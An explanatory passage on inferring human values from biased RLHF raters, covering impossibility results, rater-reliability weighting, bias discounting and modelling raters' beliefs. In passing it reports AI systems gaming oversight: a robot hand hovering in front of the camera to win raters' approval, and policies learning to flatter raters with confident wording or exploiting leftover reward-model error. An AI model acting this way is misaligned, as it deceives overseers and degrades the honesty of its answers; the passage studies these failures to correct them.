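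Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a version of this. They divide a person into a reward function R, which is what she wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all her biases. If π is her behaviour, then:

p(R) = π

Any planner and reward function that satisfy this equation explain her behaviour equally well. Suppose a rater always picks the friendlier of two answers. At least four explanations fit:

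| Explanation | What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | Friendly answers | Picks what she wants most |
| Anti-rational | Unfriendly answers | Picks what she wants least |
| Fixed habit | Nothing | Clicks on the friendlier answer regardless |
| Biased | Medically sound answers | Lets a friendly tone override what she wants |

All four predict the same click in every comparison, so more comparisons won't separate them. Any reward function can be made to fit any behaviour in this way, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces the behaviour anyway. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever an AI system does for this person, some reward function that fits her behaviour makes the system's shortfall at least half the worst possible.

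The anti-rational explanation sounds contrived, and scientists usually dismiss contrived explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't work here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity and written K. A program that generates any fitting explanation can also generate the person's behaviour, by applying the planner to the reward function. A few more lines of code then turn that behaviour into a crude rational explanation, in which she gets one point for doing whatever she does and none for anything else. So:

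K(crude rational explanation) ≤ K(any explanation that fits) + c

Here c is the length of the extra lines. Similar bounds hold for the crude anti-rational explanation and the fixed habit. The true explanation also has a mirror image, which reverses the sign of her reward function and has her minimize it. The mirror image is about one line longer, so favoring simpler explanations can't distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

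Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true explanation is more complex than the crude ones, in which case a preference for simplicity would count against it. They don't prove this, but they point out that a true explanation would have to include many details, such as how much an irrelevant number shifts the price someone will pay for chocolate, and why the shift is smaller for wine. Judgments of what is irrational also differ between cultures, and a counterargument sometimes changes people's minds about them. The whole result depends on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which the true explanation is one character long. The researchers assume a language that can express operations like "reverse the sign" briefly.

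This rules out any method that reliably infers human values from behaviour and a general preference for simplicity alone. But people infer each other's values all the time. When a chess player leaves her queen undefended, onlookers agree that she blundered, not that she wanted to lose it. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share normative assumptions, their term for beliefs about what others probably want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. A developer can't get these assumptions from observation alone but can build them into the method.

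### How much an assumption buys

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how well a learner could infer rewards with modest assumptions. They simulated people walking around a 14-by-14 grid in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some planned only a few steps ahead, some gave in to small rewards on the way to large ones, and some misjudged the risk of slipping. Each type also had a noisy version that added random mistakes. A neural network learned how a simulated person turned rewards into moves, then inferred the rewards from the moves.

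To get around the impossibility result, the researchers assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way on every grid. They also needed a second assumption and tried two alternatives. One was that the learner knows the true rewards on some grids (7,000 out of 8,000). The other was that the demonstrator plans almost optimally, which they built in by first training the network on simulated optimal behaviour.

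The table shows the share of the maximum reward that a perfect planner would earn using the inferred rewards, averaged over six demonstrators without noise and six with noise.

| What the learner assumes | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal choices, exact planner | 96% | 48% |
| Optimal choices, neural planner | 87% | 47% |
| Noisy but unbiased choices, neural planner | 75% | 85% |
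| Learns the biases, knows some rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Learns the biases, starts near optimal | 87% | 86% |
| Learns the biases, no second assumption | 3% | 3% |

The version with no second assumption predicted the optimal demonstrator's moves on new grids 72% of the time, while no version with a second assumption exceeded 64%. Yet the rewards inferred without a second assumption were almost worthless. That version also scored exactly 2.6% for every demonstrator, which suggests that its inferred rewards barely depended on the demonstrator. The planner had apparently accounted for all the behaviour by itself, so the fixed-habit explanation occurred in a real network. A developer who judges a rater model by how well it predicts raters could miss this failure.

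Shah and colleagues concluded that learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but that the neural planner's imprecision outweighed this gain. For an optimal demonstrator, an exact planner reached 98% and the learned one 87%. In that comparison, however, the exact planner had the advantage of a correct assumption about the demonstrator. With noisy demonstrators, it did far worse than the learned planner. For this reason, and because neural networks have improved a great deal since 2019, I think the results are more encouraging for capable learners than the paper's summary suggests. But they come from simulated people with one simple bias each, and real raters may go wrong in different ways on different tasks.

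A developer also needs to know how accurate a rater model has to be. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives a pessimistic answer and an optimistic one. The pessimistic answer applies to actions that vary continuously, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any dataset, there could be a person whose behaviour differs from the learner's model by an arbitrarily small amount, but whose values the learner would get badly wrong. She departs from the model only in tiny ranges of actions around the ones in the dataset. These ranges barely affect her overall behaviour, but they contain everything the learner has seen.

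Such a person is very unlikely to exist, and a click on one of two answers isn't a continuous action, so the construction doesn't carry over directly to preference labels. The optimistic answer is a bound:

average of ‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) · average KL(π\* ‖ π̃)

θ\* stands for the true values and θ̃ for the inferred ones. The KL divergence measures how far the person's real behaviour, π\*, is from the model's version of it, π̃. The number c describes how sharply the probability of an action responds to a change in values. The bound requires this response to be well behaved: roughly, if raising the value of something makes an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again.

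When the only unknown is the lead in a single Bradley-Terry comparison, c is the smallest value of p(1 − p), where p is the chance that one answer wins. If no answer can win more than 73% of the time, 2/c is about 10. If an answer can win 99% of the time, 2/c is about 200. The guarantee is therefore much weaker when comparisons can be lopsided.

Hong and colleagues also used real behaviour from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players underestimated gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner had to infer the pad's location from their flights. Its estimate became more accurate as the researchers mixed more of the players' real habits into its model of them, with no sign that small modelling errors caused large mistakes.

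This bound helps anyone who already has a roughly correct rater model. If the learner estimates the confidence bonus as 1.2 instead of 1.5, it estimates B's lead as 0.7 instead of 1.0 and still ranks the answers correctly. But the bound assumes that the true values can be identified once the model of behaviour is right, so it does not solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. In the game, the researchers could tell that a crash was a mistake because they knew where the pad was.

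### Estimating how reliable each rater is

The oldest working method, which the statisticians Dawid and Skene published in 1979, requires much less of the learner. To estimate raters' accuracy without an answer key, it starts from the majority answer to each question and measures how often each rater matches it. It then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to the raters who matched more often, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

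If raters make independent mistakes and are equally accurate whichever answer is right, the best weight for a rater with accuracy a is:

weight = log(a / (1 − a))

A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.4. One good rater therefore outvotes two mediocre ones, by 2.2 to 0.8. If the good rater picks B and the other two pick A, B is right four times out of five.

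The method infers each rater's accuracy from how often the raters agree. The 90% rater agrees with each 60% rater 58% of the time, and the two 60% raters agree with each other 52% of the time. Only two sets of accuracies produce these figures: 90%, 60% and 60%, or 10%, 40% and 40%. The second set is the anti-rational explanation again. The method rules it out with the mild normative assumption that raters are right more often than they are wrong.

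The assumption fails when raters share a bias. Suppose three contractors each pick the friendlier ibuprofen answer 90% of the time when it is the worse answer, and a pharmacist picks the sounder answer 90% of the time. Any two contractors agree in 82% of cases, and each agrees with the pharmacist in 18%. From these comparisons, the method would estimate that the contractors are 90% accurate and the pharmacist 10%. It would give her a weight of −2.2, so each of her votes would count against the answer she chose.

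Reward models can include reliability too, through an extra number in the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A over B) = σ(w · (r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

Researchers call w the rationality parameter. When w is 0, the rater chooses at random, and the higher w is, the more consistently she picks the answer with the higher score. Most developers use one fixed value for all raters. Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan proposed at a 2024 workshop that w should depend on how hard a comparison is for the annotator. They estimated difficulty from clues such as clicks and time spent, or had a model predict it. A contractor who finds poems easier to judge than drug interactions would then have a higher w for poems.

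This is a sensible way to handle guesses, but it can make a shared bias worse. In the confidence example, 38% of raters pick B, which corresponds to a lead of −0.5 when w is 1. If the learner sets w to 0.5 because the topic is hard, and has enough labels to match the 38% exactly, it infers a lead of −1.0. A lower w means raters are assumed to be less consistent, so the same modest majority implies a larger difference.

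### What response times add

How long a rater takes can also show how strong her preference is, which a click doesn't record. A standard psychological account, the drift-diffusion model, describes a person gathering noisy evidence about two options until the total reaches a threshold. If v is how much better one option seems to her and h is the height of the threshold, then with noise of standard size:

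chance of choosing that option = σ(2hv)

average time = (h / v) · tanh(hv)

If h = 1 and v is 3, she picks the option 99.8% of the time and takes 0.33 units of time on average. When v is 6, she picks it practically every time and takes 0.17 units. Her choices are almost identical in the two cases, but when her preference is twice as strong, she chooses in half the time. Developers could use response times where votes alone can't distinguish a population that cares a lot from one that hardly cares.

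This method is hard to apply to chatbot answers because raters spend most of their time reading. A fast click may mean that the rater has a strong preference or that she stopped reading after the first paragraph. In the Setswana study, annotators' speed didn't predict how often they agreed. Response times also can't identify a bias. A contractor who immediately likes the friendly ibuprofen answer will click quickly, and the learner will infer a strong preference for it.

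### Discounting labels that look biased

Instead of asking whether the rater is reliable or the question hard, a developer can ask whether this particular choice looks like a known mistake. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, have a language model estimate D, the probability that a cognitive bias influenced the rater's choice. They then set:

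w = σ(k · (T − D))

The weight w is near 1 for a label that looks sound and near 0 for one that looks biased. T is the level of suspicion at which a label loses half its weight, and k controls how sharply the weight falls.

Horter and colleagues give one example from a famous psychology experiment, the Linda problem, in which people read about a politically active philosophy graduate called Linda and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, although it can't be more likely than the first. This method reduces the weight of labels from people who make that mistake and leaves the other labels' weight unchanged. They see this as an advantage over adjusting w for the whole question, which would also discount the correct answers.

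Suppose three labels favour the biased answer for every one that favours the correct answer. The reward model will score the correct answer higher only if each label favouring it has more than three times the weight of each of the others. With k = 10 and T = 0.5, estimates of 20% for the labels favouring the correct answer and 80% for the others give weights of 0.95 and 0.05, which is enough. Estimates of 45% and 55% give 0.62 and 0.38, and the biased answer still scores higher. Using the same w for every label cannot reverse the majority, because it only stretches or shrinks the scores.

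The researchers tested this on questions designed to trigger 29 biases. They trained a reward model on simulated labels, used it to train a 7-billion-parameter language model, and measured how often that model answered correctly. Before this training, the language model answered correctly 42.4% of the time.

| Biased labels per correct label | Fixed w | Adjusted w |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
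| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

These gains depend on how well the judge can pick out the biased answer. Where it did so more than 85% of the time, the share of correct answers rose by over 80 percentage points. For the four biases where it was close to guessing, the share rose by at most one point. The researchers also used a small set of examples with known answers to choose k and T and to correct the judge where its judgments were consistently reversed, so the method needed some clean labels, as Li and Cai's result would suggest.

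It's less clear what the human labels contributed. On a smaller dataset, the judge identified the biased answer in 98% of pairs, so a developer could have skipped the raters and used the judge's own choices. Discounting makes more sense when the judge can recognise a typical error but doesn't know what the person would otherwise have preferred. Textbook biases with a correct answer don't test that case. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule what people say they want risks paternalism, and they defend overruling people only for biases that psychologists have documented well. In the example about the friend's fiancé, a judge that classed tact as a bias would discount the labels of 40% of the raters.

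### Modelling what the rater believes

Raters with good values sometimes give wrong labels because they hold a false belief about what the AI did. In an early OpenAI experiment, raters watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes only hovered between the camera and the ball, and raters who thought it had succeeded rewarded it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes interpreting such a label as a judgment of what the rater believed she saw. A learning algorithm with a model of the illusion would then infer from her approval that she wants the hand to grasp the ball.

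They describe each piece of behaviour by its features, and assume that a rater's values are a weighted sum of them:

true value = Σ over features of (how far the feature is present × how much she values it)

rating = Σ over features of (how far she believes it is present × how much she values it)

The learner observes the ratings. If the rater's beliefs in each case are also known, the learner can solve the second equation for her values and substitute them into the first.

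In one of their examples, a rater sees a valid program with a security flaw that she doesn't notice and rates it 4. She then rates another valid program −6 after noticing its security flaw. The learner can work out that she values validity at 4 and a security flaw at −10, and so correct her rating of the first program to −6 without anyone pointing out the flaw to her.

This works only because she noticed a flaw somewhere. If she had missed every one, her ratings would be consistent with her placing any value on security flaws, including a large positive one. Lang and Forré prove more generally that a learner with no other information about her values can recover the value of all behaviour if and only if the features of every possible behaviour are a weighted combination of the feature lists she believed she saw. Other information can fill some gaps. For instance, if the learner has the information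 that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons to the same degree, it needs a child's reaction to only one of the two.

The theory applies to a learner with an accurate model of the rater's beliefs, which nobody has. Lang and Forré show that a more general model is enough if it can represent everything the true one can and still leaves no ambiguity. They suggest building one from a large language model's internal features, but they haven't tried it. A stronger language model would presumably have more of the necessary concepts, so a rater model built this way should improve with capability. It can't help with flaws that no rater notices, which include most of what matters in the two cancer plans.

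Raters also have beliefs about what the AI will do next. In an example from Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, a self-driving car can take a short road along a cliff edge or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver and worse for a clumsy one, so a rater's preference depends on how well she thinks the car will drive after training. They model this as:

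P(path 1 over path 2) = σ(α · (A₁ − A₂))

A₁ and A₂ add up how much better each action on a path is than the car's usual choice, assuming the car then drives as the rater expects. The number α sets how consistently she chooses.

The first test used a simulated grid with a cliff, where the agent sometimes moved at random and the simulated rater could be wrong about how often. An agent that never moved at random earned 7.9 points on average when the rater knew this, and 3.5 when she thought half of its moves were random. An agent that moved at random half the time lost 7.4 points on average with an accurate rater, and 8.5 with one who thought none of its moves were random. However, an agent with 10% random moves did better when the rater wrongly thought it made none.

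They then asked people to compare videos of a simulated car driving legally, one faster and one more cautious. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Each group had 46 people after quality checks. Those who had seen the crash chose cautious driving more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, the analysis used only answers that people gave with extreme confidence, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

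A chatbot rater might likewise accept the breezy ibuprofen answer because she assumes the chatbot would warn the user if they later mentioned swollen ankles. As a remedy that needs no mathematics, Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters what the system can't do and showing them its latest behaviour as training goes on.

### What people still have to supply

A very capable learner could build most of these rater models itself. Its training text describes many tired, flattered and confused people, and large preference datasets would let it refine the models. It could probably estimate how much raters favour a confident tone, and how this varies by topic and time of day, far better than a psychologist could. But it would still need to know whether this preference counts as a mistake.

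People often say which of their choices they regret, and these statements in the training text become evidence of mistakes once the learner assumes that people are usually right about their own errors. Without that assumption, the statements are only more behaviour in Armstrong and Mindermann's framework, and an anti-rational explanation can fit them as easily as it fits clicks. The assumption is small, and a language model may well have learned it already. Somebody still has to choose it and check that the model is using it, because a model can predict well with a wrong assumption, but the theorem doesn't show that developers must write out a full theory of human error.

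Suppose a developer decides that a rater's choice after a pharmacist's explanation has more authority than her choice before it. The developer can then measure the confidence bonus by comparing the two. If 38% of raters pick B before the explanation and 73% do afterwards, the bonus is the difference in log-odds, 1.5. With 100 judgments before and 100 from different raters after, the estimate would usually fall between 0.9 and 2.1. Any estimate above 0.5 puts B ahead, so a few hundred careful judgments could correct the ranking in a much larger dataset, provided that the bonus is similar on other topics.

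That precision isn't enough for heavy optimization. If the learner subtracts 1.2 when the true bonus is 1.5, confident wording still gets 0.3 too much reward. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, a policy that initially used confident and hesitant wording equally often would end up favouring confident wording by 20 to one, even where it makes the answer no better. Subtracting 1.8 would favour hesitant wording by the same ratio. With no correction, the odds of confident wording would be about three million to one, so the rater model helps enormously, but the policy will exploit whatever error is left in it.

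The main objection to rater models is that they can be used to please raters as well as to correct for their errors. Once a developer knows that a confident tone adds 1.5 points to a rating, it can subtract those points from the reward or train a policy to gain them by sounding confident. A company could also use the same knowledge to keep users talking to its chatbot, since users have much the same weaknesses as raters.

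This objection is strongest when raters' approval remains the reward, because better knowledge of the rater then helps the policy score higher. It is weaker as a reason not to build explicit rater models. A policy can learn without one that a confident tone raises its reward, through trial and error in ordinary RLHF, and a capable model has probably learned this before RLHF begins. Without a rater model, developers would have the same flattering policy and no estimate of the bias to subtract. People can also inspect and dispute an explicit model's assumptions. For example, a pharmacist who reads that the learner treats every preference for confident advice as a mistake could object that patients sometimes need a firm answer, such as when they should stop taking a drug immediately.
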